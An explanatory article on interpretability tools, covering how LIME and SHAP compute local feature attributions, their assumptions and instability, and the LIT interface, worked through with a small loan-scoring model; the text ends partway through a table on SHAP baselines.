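# Interactive interpretability tools such as LIT, and the trade-offs of LIME and SHAP explanations

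## What a local explanation is

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave one particular prediction. People want one when, for example, a bank's software refuses a mortgage or a hospital's software flags a patient as having the flu. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are two of the most popular methods for producing local explanations. LIT, a tool that Google researchers released in 2020, lets users view and test them in a browser.

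*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, describes a typical case. Alice applies for a home mortgage. The bank relies on a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, which uses her income, credit score, education and age. The bank rejects her application. Alice wants to know why, and what she could do differently next time. These questions can have quite different answers, though they are easy to confuse.

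### Models, features and black boxes

A model here is a function that takes an input and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The separate pieces of the input are its features. A feature can be a borrower's income, a word in a film review, or a patch of similar pixels in a photograph. The features in an explanation can differ from the quantities the model uses internally. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, notes that a text classifier may convert words into lists of numbers that people can't interpret, while the explanation refers only to whether a word is present.

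People treat a model as a black box when they consider only its inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. The model may be a neural network with millions of internal numbers or a short formula that a bank keeps secret. An explanation method that needs only inputs and outputs works on either.

A model small enough to check by hand can illustrate the remaining terms. It scores loan applicants on three yes/no features, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: steady income (A), long credit history (B), and home ownership (C).

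score = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.60AB

Every applicant starts with 0.10. A steady income adds 0.20. A long credit history adds another 0.60, but only for someone who also has a steady income, because the product AB is 0 unless both are 1. The lender asks about C, but the model never uses it. An applicant who has all three scores 0.90, and the table lists the effect of removing a feature, which here means setting it to 0.

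| Features of the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| All three present | 0.90 |
| A removed | 0.10 |
| B removed | 0.30 |
| A and B removed | 0.10 |
| C removed | 0.90 |

The formula is a global explanation because it covers every possible applicant. An explanation of why this woman scored 0.90 is local. The difference matters because a feature can be important in general but irrelevant to a particular person. Credit history, for example, has the largest coefficient in the formula but changes nothing for someone without a steady income. Banks may need both kinds of explanation. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) reports that regulators often require banks to use credit-scoring models that are comprehensible as a whole, but that a comprehensible model does not necessarily make each of its decisions explainable.

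The loan model is simple enough that it hardly needs a separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A large neural network is too complex to serve as its own explanation, so people use post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after training. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe this procedure as an algorithm that takes a function f and a point x₀ and returns an explanation E(f, x₀). The explanation might be a list of scores, a small decision tree, or another input to compare with the original.

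### Attributions, perturbations and baselines

LIME and SHAP produce feature attributions, which give each feature a score for its share in one prediction, positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed it down. In Ribeiro and colleagues' opening example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and a doctor learns that sneezing and headache counted towards this prediction while the absence of fatigue counted against it. The scores can also be in the units of the output. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show a SHAP explanation for a borrower with an above-average estimated probability of default, in which the size of the loan accounts for an increase of roughly 2.5%. Attribution is a narrow kind of explanation, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish from explanations that consist of rules, comparable examples, or statements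 about what would have had to be different for the prediction to change.

Getting such numbers out of a black box requires changing the input and seeing how the output changes. Each changed copy of the input is called a perturbation. The lower rows of the table above are perturbations of the loan applicant. For text, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure as deleting, masking or replacing a token (a word or piece of a word) and measuring the difference in the output.

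Removing one feature at a time is not enough to determine each feature's share of the score. Removing A lowers the applicant's score by 0.80 and removing B lowers it by 0.60, for a total of 1.40, but removing both lowers it by only 0.80. The total counts the 0.60 from the AB term twice, because removing either feature removes that term. Any method that assigns shares needs a rule for the part of the score that depends on two features together, and LIME and SHAP use different rules.

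Each share is also a share of the difference between the prediction and a baseline, which is the reference input or reference population against which a method explains the prediction. If the baseline is an applicant with none of the three features, the woman in the example scores 0.80 higher. If the baseline is instead an applicant with a steady income and a short credit history, who scores 0.30, she scores 0.60 higher, and the whole difference belongs to B because the two applicants do not differ in A.

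Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that just multiplies two numbers. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Each number gets half the credit if the baseline is (0, 0), because neither can raise the output without the other. If the baseline is (1, 0), the second number gets all the credit. They consider both answers valid because each belongs to a different comparison. In practice, the baseline may be all zeros, the population average, a sample of the training data or, for a picture, a blurred copy.

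### Three questions that users confuse

A feature attribution is about what the model computed. People often read it as if it also showed what would change the model's output, or what causes the outcome in the world. For the flu patient, sneezing raised the model's score for flu. Removing sneezing from the record would probably lower the score, but might not change the diagnosis. Sneezing doesn't cause flu, and a drug that stopped the sneezing would not cure the infection.

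Alice wants to know what she could do differently to change the output, and the usual answer is a counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who did not get a loan with an annual income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. They look for small changes that lead to the result a person wants, though they think several suggestions may be more useful than the single smallest change, since some things about a person are easier to change than others. The advice holds only as long as the lender keeps the same model.

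One cannot get this advice from an attribution. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that denies someone credit, where annual income and loan amount weighed most in the decision. The applicant still does not know whether she would have to change one of them or both, or whether even changing both would fail.

Part of the trouble is that a lender must still turn a score into a decision. It sets a cut-off and may consider other factors, such as an interest rate high enough to make a risky loan worthwhile. Suppose the lender with the small loan model approves every score above 0.25. Without her long credit history, the applicant's score would fall by 0.60 to 0.30, and she would still get the loan. With a cut-off of 0.50, she would be refused. Under that stricter rule, somebody with neither a steady income nor a long credit history would need to acquire both, because the income alone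 brings the score to 0.30 and the credit history alone leaves it at 0.10.

A local explanation can be true of a model that is wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues mention a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief but has no bearing on anyone's honesty. A lender's model could contain a similar quirk, so that changing the birth date on the form would change the score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe that causes inside a computer system are comparatively easy to establish, because one can alter the inputs and watch the output. It is harder to establish what causes people to repay loans, fall ill or become customers.

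SHAP's documentation warns against reading its scores as causal effects. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate the customers of a subscription product and train a model to predict who will renew. According to the SHAP scores, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. This pattern is real and useful for forecasting revenue. It arises because people who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs and report them, but renew anyway. Because the data are simulated, the true effects are known. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one makes renewal less likely. A company that added bugs because of these scores would therefore lose customers.

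Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, write the causal question as a formula:

Δᵢ = E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

Here Y is the outcome and E is its average. The expression do(Xᵢ = +1) means that somebody sets feature i to one standard deviation above its mean, rather than selecting cases in which it is already high. The formula contains no predictive model, so a feature's usefulness to a model can differ from its effect on the outcome. A consequence of the outcome, like the sneezing, can be an excellent predictor with no effect. A cause can also add little to a model's predictions if it acts only through another input. For example, if a new job leads to a steady income and the income leads to repayment, a model that already has income as an input could give the job almost no weight, even though the job caused the repayment.

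Whether the question is about the model or the world depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts loan applicants, who want to know why the model produced its prediction, with biologists, who train a model hoping to learn about an underlying causal relationship. Researchers fairly often confuse the two questions in print. Sarpong and Commey list claims from published applied papers, including that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and that a feature with a higher score matters more for the underlying phenomenon. They treat both as causal misreadings, but the first is a mistake about how the model responds, while the second is a mistake about the world.

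### Faithful and convincing explanations

An explanation of what the model computed can look right and still be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its prediction, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. Suppose the lender told the loan applicant that she scored 0.90 because she owns her home. Many people would accept that, since homeowners sound like safe borrowers. But it is false, because the table shows that the score is still 0.90 with C removed.

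Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that colours the words of a text, supposedly by importance. It actually colours random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking displays more and so do better at their task, although the colours have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals,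 as a separate quality from faithfulness and plausibility.

Asking people what they think of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Faithfulness has to be tested against the model, for instance by erasing the words that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to report how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, rather than label it faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so the two will differ on some inputs.

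### LIME, SHAP and LIT in brief

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many perturbed copies of an input and collects the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model, called a surrogate model, to these results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The surrogate model's coefficients are the explanation.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from a base value, the expected output when none of the features are known. It divides the difference between this value and the actual prediction among the features, using a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

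LIT, the Language Interpretability Tool, is an interface with no attribution method of its own. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a design based on three questions: why a model made a prediction, when it performs poorly, and what happens under a controlled change in the input. A user can look at the attribution scores for a sentence, edit the sentence, see how the prediction changes, and check whether the pattern holds across a dataset.

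## LIME and the husky and newsgroup classifiers

20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from internet discussion groups, is a standard benchmark for text classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues used part of it to train a classifier that tells messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier correctly labeled 94% of the held-out test messages, which would normally be a good reason to trust it. But when they used LIME to explain one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with religion or atheism. "Posting", which comes from the message header, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

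The fault lay in the data, so it also affected a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). In O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction for practitioners, the same researchers report that this model reached 92.4% on the task and also relied on "posting".

### How LIME computes an explanation

LIME first describes the input in parts that a person can recognise, a description that Ribeiro and colleagues call the interpretable representation. For a message with 100 different words, it is a list of 100 ones, and a perturbed copy has a 0 for each missing word. For a photograph, the parts are superpixels, or connected patches of similar pixels, and a 0 means that LIME has turned the patch grey. Numbers in a table can't be deleted like words, so the software divides each column into four bins with about equal numbers of training cases.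 A perturbed copy gets a 1 for a column if its value falls in the same bin as the original. An explanation might then give a score to "income between £28,000 and £41,000" instead of to income.

The next step is to make the copies. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the software does it for text. It draws a random number of words to remove, picks that many words at random, and deletes every occurrence of each. It makes 5,000 copies by default, and the model returns a probability for each one. Copies that resemble the original then count for more, according to the weight

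π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original input, z is a copy, and D(x, z) is the distance between them. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The weight is 1 for an identical copy, 0.37 for a copy at distance σ, and 0.02 at twice that distance.

The explanation is the simple model that best imitates the black box on these weighted copies:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

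L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The black-box model f gives the output f(z) for the copy z. The surrogate model g comes from a family G of simple models. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models, g(z′) = w · z′, where z′ is the copy's list of ones and zeros and w holds one coefficient for each part. The surrogate's output is the sum of the coefficients of the parts that are present, plus a constant that the software adds. The loss L is the sum, over all copies, of the squared difference between the two models' outputs multiplied by the copy's weight. Ω(g) keeps the explanation short because it is 0 for a surrogate with at most K features and infinite for one with more. "Argmin" selects the g with the smallest sum of L and Ω(g), and ξ(x) is the resulting explanation.

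Trying every possible set of features would take too long, since there are more than a billion ways to choose 6 words out of 100. LIME therefore selects the K features with Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients. The larger the penalty, the more coefficients become exactly 0, so LIME can adjust it until K features remain. It then refits those features by ordinary least squares, without the penalty. The LIME package differs a little from the paper. According to its documentation, it adds features one at a time when K is 6 or less, and it fits the final model by ridge regression, which has a milder penalty.

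LIME has to query the model many times. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues produced an explanation of a random forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop. An explanation of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about 10 minutes. LIME fits an ordinary regression, which yields SHAP scores if the weights are chosen differently.

### Which predictions to show

One explanation is not enough to judge a whole model, and nobody has time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues suppose that a user will look at B explanations, and they propose a method called submodular pick to choose them. It puts the explanations of all n inputs into a table W, in which the entry W_ij is the absolute size of feature j's coefficient for input i. Each feature then gets an overall importance, and each set V of inputs gets a coverage:

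I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

c(V) = the sum of I_j over all features j that appear in at least one explanation in V

Each feature counts only once, even if several of the chosen explanations contain it, so a second explanation with the same words adds nothing. Suppose two messages were classified because of the words "Posting" and "Host", and a third because of "church" and "Bible". A user with time to read two messages should see one of the first two and the third.

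Finding the set with the highest coverage is computationally hard in general, so the method repeatedly adds whichever input raises coverage most until it has B inputs. Because coverage has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, the result always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The method works for words because the same word can occur in many messages. A patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, and Ribeiro and colleagues left that problem open.

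### What people did with the explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism to test how badly the newsgroup classifier would do on text from outside the newsgroups. They also trained a second version of the classifier after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back newsgroup messages | Accuracy on the new web pages |
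|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Random guessing would give 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little that carried over to them. Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by their accuracy on newsgroup messages would have chosen the one that did worse on the web pages.

The researchers then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each worker saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six messages, with six words per explanation. The task had four versions, with 100 workers in each. The words came from either LIME or a simpler "greedy" method, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, and the messages came from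 either submodular pick or a random draw.

Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four versions. LIME did better than the greedy method, and submodular pick did much better than random choice. Since the greedy lists also worked well, part of the benefit must have come from showing people any reasonable list of influential words. The task also suited the workers, because they needed no training to see that the word "Posting" is poor evidence of atheism.

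In another experiment, workers repaired the original classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explanations, each showing ten words, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked, and showed explanations from each of the ten new classifiers to five new people. Another such round produced 250 classifiers. The workers did not know that the web pages existed, yet accuracy on those pages rose. Each worker took 3.6 minutes per round on average. With submodular pick, each chain of three workers removed about 200 words, of which at least half of the workers had marked 174. When the messages were chosen at random, each chain removed 157 words.

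The husky study used a deliberately bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions, of which eight were correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it distinguished the animals, then answered the same questions with LIME's explanations next to the photographs. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

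| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study was small and had no control group. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without any explanation, and most of them, 17 out of 27, had not trusted the classifier to begin with. The flaw was also easy for LIME to display, since snow fills whole patches of a picture and is easy to name. The study is good evidence that LIME can expose a flaw of this kind, but it doesn't show how often people would miss a subtler one.

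### Tests against models with known answers

A list of words can persuade people without being faithful to the model, so Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME without human subjects. They trained two types of classifier on reviews of books and DVDs: logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and decision trees. A person can read both types directly, and the researchers limited them to at most ten features per review, so they knew which features were truly important. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of those features on average.

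This result has a narrow scope. The models had to be simple enough for people to know the right answer, but people want LIME for complex models. The test also checked only whether the important words appeared in the list, not whether their scores were the right size.

Another test included models too complex to interpret directly. The researchers declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. They then measured how well LIME's surrogate model predicted these changes. On a 0 to 100 scale that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7, and the greedy method between 45.0 and 58.1. LIME therefore did well on complex models too, though the test covered only the classification of reviews by the words in them.

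### What LIME assumes

LIME relies on the model being close to linear near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if it is not, there may be no faithful linear explanation. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) study a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is at or below zero, and features 3 and 4 when it is above zero. For an input where feature 6 is below zero, LIME struggles to pick out features 1 and 2, because its altered copies of the input have values of feature 6 on both sides of zero.

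The model's output must also be meaningful for the perturbed copies. Nobody would write a message with half its words missing, and a photograph with grey patches looks unlike those in the training data. The parts LIME hides must also suit the model. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch is responsible for the tone, so hiding patches cannot explain the prediction.

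Finally, LIME's distance measure has to reflect what makes two inputs similar. Mardaoui and Garreau show that for text, the weight of a copy depends only on how many different words were removed, so deleting "not" from a review moves the copy as far from the original as deleting "the" does.

The kernel width determines how far the neighbourhood extends. LIME's default is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns for tables, and 0.25 for images. The documentation gives 25 for text, but Mardaoui and Garreau explain that this is equivalent to 0.25 because the code multiplies the distance by 100. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

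These defaults make neighbourhoods large, so a "local" explanation is an average over a good part of the data. The software uses 2σ² instead of σ² in the weight formula. With the default width, a text that has lost a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, and one that has lost half still has a weight of 0.50. For tables, the squared distance is the number of columns in which the copy falls in a different bin from the original. A copy that differs in every column has a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or 0.41, however many columns there are. By default, the software also samples numerical columns around the average of the data rather than around the case it explains.

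### The loan model at different kernel widths

The loan model from the previous section shows how the width affects the scores. An applicant has a steady income (A), a long credit history (B) and a home (C), and the model computes 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.60AB. Three yes/no features give eight possible copies, including the original, so one can use each once instead of sampling at random.

Suppose first that all eight copies have equal weight. LIME's coefficient for A is then the average score of the copies with a steady income minus the average score of those without. Copies with a steady income score 0.90 or 0.30, depending on B, for an average of 0.60. Copies without one always score 0.10, so the coefficient for A is 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 for B and 0 for C.

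When the kernel is very narrow, copies missing two or three features have almost no influence compared with copies missing one, so the surrogate fits the single removals exactly. The coefficients are then 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B, and their sum of 1.40 includes the AB term twice.

Intermediate widths give intermediate results. If a copy missing one feature has weight v and a copy missing two has weight v², then B gets 0.60/(1 + v) and A gets 0.20 more than B.

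| Kernel width | Weight of a copy without one feature | A | B | Sum of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1.30 (the default for three columns) | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.26 |
| Very narrow | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 |

Each row correctly measures a slightly different effect. The first row measures a feature's effect averaged over applicants who may or may not have the others, and the last row measures the effect of losing one feature while keeping the rest. A user who sees only "credit history: 0.34" can't tell which effect the number measures, or that the 0.60 in the formula depends on two features together.

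The surrogate can also be wrong about the case it explains. With equal weights, its constant is −0.05, so it gives the applicant a score of −0.05 + 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.75, while her actual score is 0.90.

### Features that vanish from an explanation

In the loan model the width changes the size of the coefficients, but A always stays ahead of B. Worse can happen with numerical features, even in a model that is perfectly linear. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME converges to for a linear model when the number of copies is large. In one of their examples the model has ten features but uses only two of them:

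f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂

The features x₁ and x₂ matter equally to the model, with opposite signs. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gives them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, and the other eight features correctly get 0, apart from sampling noise. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ disappears too. Someone reading that explanation would conclude that the model ignores x₂, although it relies on x₂ as much as on x₁.

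The cause is the division into bins. LIME's feature is whether a copy's value lies in the same bin as the original value, so its coefficient compares the model's average output inside the bin with the average outside it. The weights decide where these averages lie. With a wide kernel the weighted copies centre on the mean of the data, and with a narrow one they centre on the case. At some width in between, the centre may fall exactly in the middle of the bin. Copies above the bin then balance copies below it, the two averages are equal, and the coefficient is 0 however steep the model is. Garreau and von Luxburg's condition for this can be written as

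ν² = σ² · (ξ − m) / (m − μ)

Here ν is the kernel width, μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, ξ is its value in the case at hand, and m is the midpoint of the bin containing that value. The right-hand side must be positive, so a feature can drop out only if the midpoint lies between the mean and the value. For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a bin from 0 to 0.67, and a value of 0.50, this happens at a kernel width of about 0.7.

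The same analysis partly supports LIME. For a linear model, each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, and features that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero. But the factor of proportionality depends on the feature and the width, so Garreau and von Luxburg advise against attaching much importance to the size of a coefficient. They also prove that the surrogate's output generally differs from the model's at the case being explained, as it did for the loan applicant.

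Their first analysis simplified parts of the software, including the distance measure. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, stay close to the default version and again find widths at which coefficients cancel. They also show that an explanation depends only on the case's bins, so two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If one of them earns a pound more and crosses a boundary, the explanation can change completely, even when the model's output hardly changes.

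Text has no bins, but the kernel width still matters. In one document, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. A user would therefore conclude that the word counted in favour of the predicted class at the default width of 0.25, but against it with a narrower kernel. However, they also prove that LIME gives large coefficients to the words that matter when the model is linear or a simple decision tree. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reports a similar result for linear models and simple shape detectors. LIME thus seems fairly reliable for simple models, except for its sensitivity to the choice of width.

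### Different explanations from run to run

LIME draws its altered copies of an input at random, so two runs can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to this noise, but later measurements were less favourable. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 features, with about 95% accuracy. They ran LIME on one prediction 100 times, using 1,000 copies and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared in every explanation.

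They measured the agreement between runs with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical lists. In 20 further runs on the tumour classifier, the average was 0.61 for the top feature alone and 0.59 for the top five. They also trained a neural network to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 600 features (25 measurements at each of 24 points in time). For one patient, the average for the top five was 0.18. The index is 0.11 when two lists of five share one feature and 0.25 when they share two, so a doctor who ran LIME twice for this patient would typically get lists with only one or two features in common.

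The number of features explains part of this, since 1,000 copies are few for estimating 600 coefficients. Lasso adds to the problem because, when two features matter about equally, a little noise decides which one it keeps and which one it drops. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cites earlier work in which LIME coloured the patches of an image differently from one run to the next.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, studied a different kind of instability, in which the input changes very slightly. They look within a small distance ε of an input x for the neighbour x* whose explanation differs most, relative to its distance:

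L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x*)‖ / ‖x − x*‖

E(x) is the list of scores for x. A high L means that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation. LIME's explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a neural network. The researchers also added faint noise to an image given to a network that reads handwritten digits. The network's confidence barely changed, but several methods gave clearly different explanations, and LIME was among the worst. LIME gives one score to a whole patch, so adding or removing a patch changes the explanation for many pixels at once. Some of the difference may also come from random sampling, because LIME draws new copies for every image.

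Explanations may not need to be stable when the model is not. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that reacts to background noise differently in each picture. A programmer looking for bugs would want the explanation to show this, while someone studying the objects in the pictures would want to see the parts the model relies on consistently. This defence of unstable explanations does not cover explanations that differ between runs on the same model and input.

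### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to make more copies, but the number needed isn't known in advance. S-LIME, by Zhou and colleagues, sets the number during the run. Before Lasso adds each feature, S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate is ahead of the runner-up by more than chance would explain. If it isn't, S-LIME calculates how many copies are needed to tell the two apart, makes them, and starts again. For the tumour classifier, with up to 10,000 copies, agreement became perfect on the top four features and was 0.85 on all five. For the sepsis patient, it rose from 0.18 to 0.78, with a limit of 100,000 copies.

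This can take up to a hundred times as many queries to the model. For a network that needs 10 minutes per explanation, as Inception did on Ribeiro and colleagues' laptop, a hundredfold increase would mean about 17 hours. More copies also don't make the linear model fit the network better, so a stable explanation can still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues caution that a linear model with a few features may be unsuitable for a network like the one for sepsis.

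Another fix is to replace the random copies with real cases from the training data. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a version of LIME that does this. It gives the same answer every time but may approximate the model badly where there are few training cases. OptiLIME itself looks for a kernel width that balances stability against closeness to the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that there is a trade-off between the two for a variant of LIME with continuous perturbations. It shows that an explanation can change no faster than the model's steepest slope divided by twice the size of the perturbations. Halving the perturbations makes the explanation more local but doubles that limit.

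More recent work tends to replace the sampling or the linear surrogate. *ABLE* (2025) lists several variants of LIME that choose their copies differently. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws copies from a small ball around the input and fits a curved function to them, and its errors are significantly lower than LIME's at the default width. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a kind of decision tree as the surrogate. Such surrogates can represent a product like AB in the loan model, which a linear one cannot. But they don't give one number per feature, and that simplicity is much of LIME's appeal.

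Users of the ordinary version can at least check its output. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), an applied study of energy systems, runs LIME ten times on each case with different random seeds and measures how much the coefficients vary. It also reports R², which measures how much of the variation in the model's outputs for the copies is reproduced by the surrogate. The LIME software returns this figure with every explanation.

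But a high R² does not prove that an explanation is good. According to the documentation of ELI5, a software library with its own version of LIME, the copies may be too easy to fit, or the weights may leave a neighbourhood too small to be interesting. This problem occurs in the loan example with the very narrow kernel, where R² is almost 1 and every run gives the same coefficients. Yet for an applicant with neither a steady income nor a long credit history, the surrogate predicts a score of −0.50, while the model gives 0.10.

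## SHAP and the division of a prediction among features

The sum of LIME's scores for the loan applicant ranged from 0.80 to 1.40, depending on the kernel width. SHAP has no kernel width to choose, and its scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It divides that difference among the features using a rule from cooperative game theory.

### The Shapley value

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's marginal contribution is the profit with her minus the profit without her. This amount is hard to turn into a fair wage because it depends on who else is there. For example, a salesman adds nothing on a day when nobody has made anything to sell.

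Lloyd Shapley's solution was to imagine the employees arriving one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order of arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". As a formula, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

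Here n is the number of players, S is a group of players, |S| is its size, and v(S) is what the group earns by itself. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, the number of orders in which three people can arrive. For every group that doesn't include player i, the formula multiplies the group's gain when i joins by the fraction of all orders in which exactly this group arrives before i. It then adds up the results.

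### Features as players

Lundberg and Lee treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payout. The value v(S) is then the model's expected output when only the features in S are known.

A model that takes three inputs can't run on one, whereas a company can open with two employees missing. Chen and colleagues therefore stress that a machine-learning model can be treated as a cooperative game only after someone defines what it means for a feature to be absent. The simplest definition replaces each absent feature's value with the corresponding value from a baseline input.

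With the all-zero baseline, the loan model 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.60AB gives the applicant a starting score of 0.10. Her steady income (A), long credit history (B) and home (C) are then added one at a time.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
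| C, B, A | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

Feature A raises the prediction by 0.20 when added first and by 0.80 when added after B, for an average of 0.50. Feature B raises it by 0 when added first and by 0.60 when added after A, for an average of 0.30. The two contributions sum to 0.80 in either order, so their averages do too. This total is the difference between the applicant's prediction of 0.90 and the baseline's 0.10.

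A quicker way to get the same answer is to split each term in the model's formula equally among the features it contains. A gets all 0.20 from its own term, and A and B each get 0.30 from the AB term.

### A different baseline

Suppose instead that the lender compares the applicant with its population of applicants. Half of them have a steady income, half have a long credit history, and the two are independent. v(S) is now the score averaged over the values that the absent features take in the population.

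| Features known | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| A | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.90 |

A adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes after B, so its share is the average, 0.325. B adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after A, so its share is 0.225. C still gets nothing. The shares sum to 0.55, which is the applicant's 0.90 minus the population average of 0.35.

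The first set of shares compares the applicant with someone who has nothing in her favour. The second compares her with everybody, and Chen and colleagues note that it equals the average of the results for each possible baseline person. For the loan model there are four kinds of person, all equally common:

| The applicant compared with someone who has | That person's score | Share of A | Share of B |
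|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
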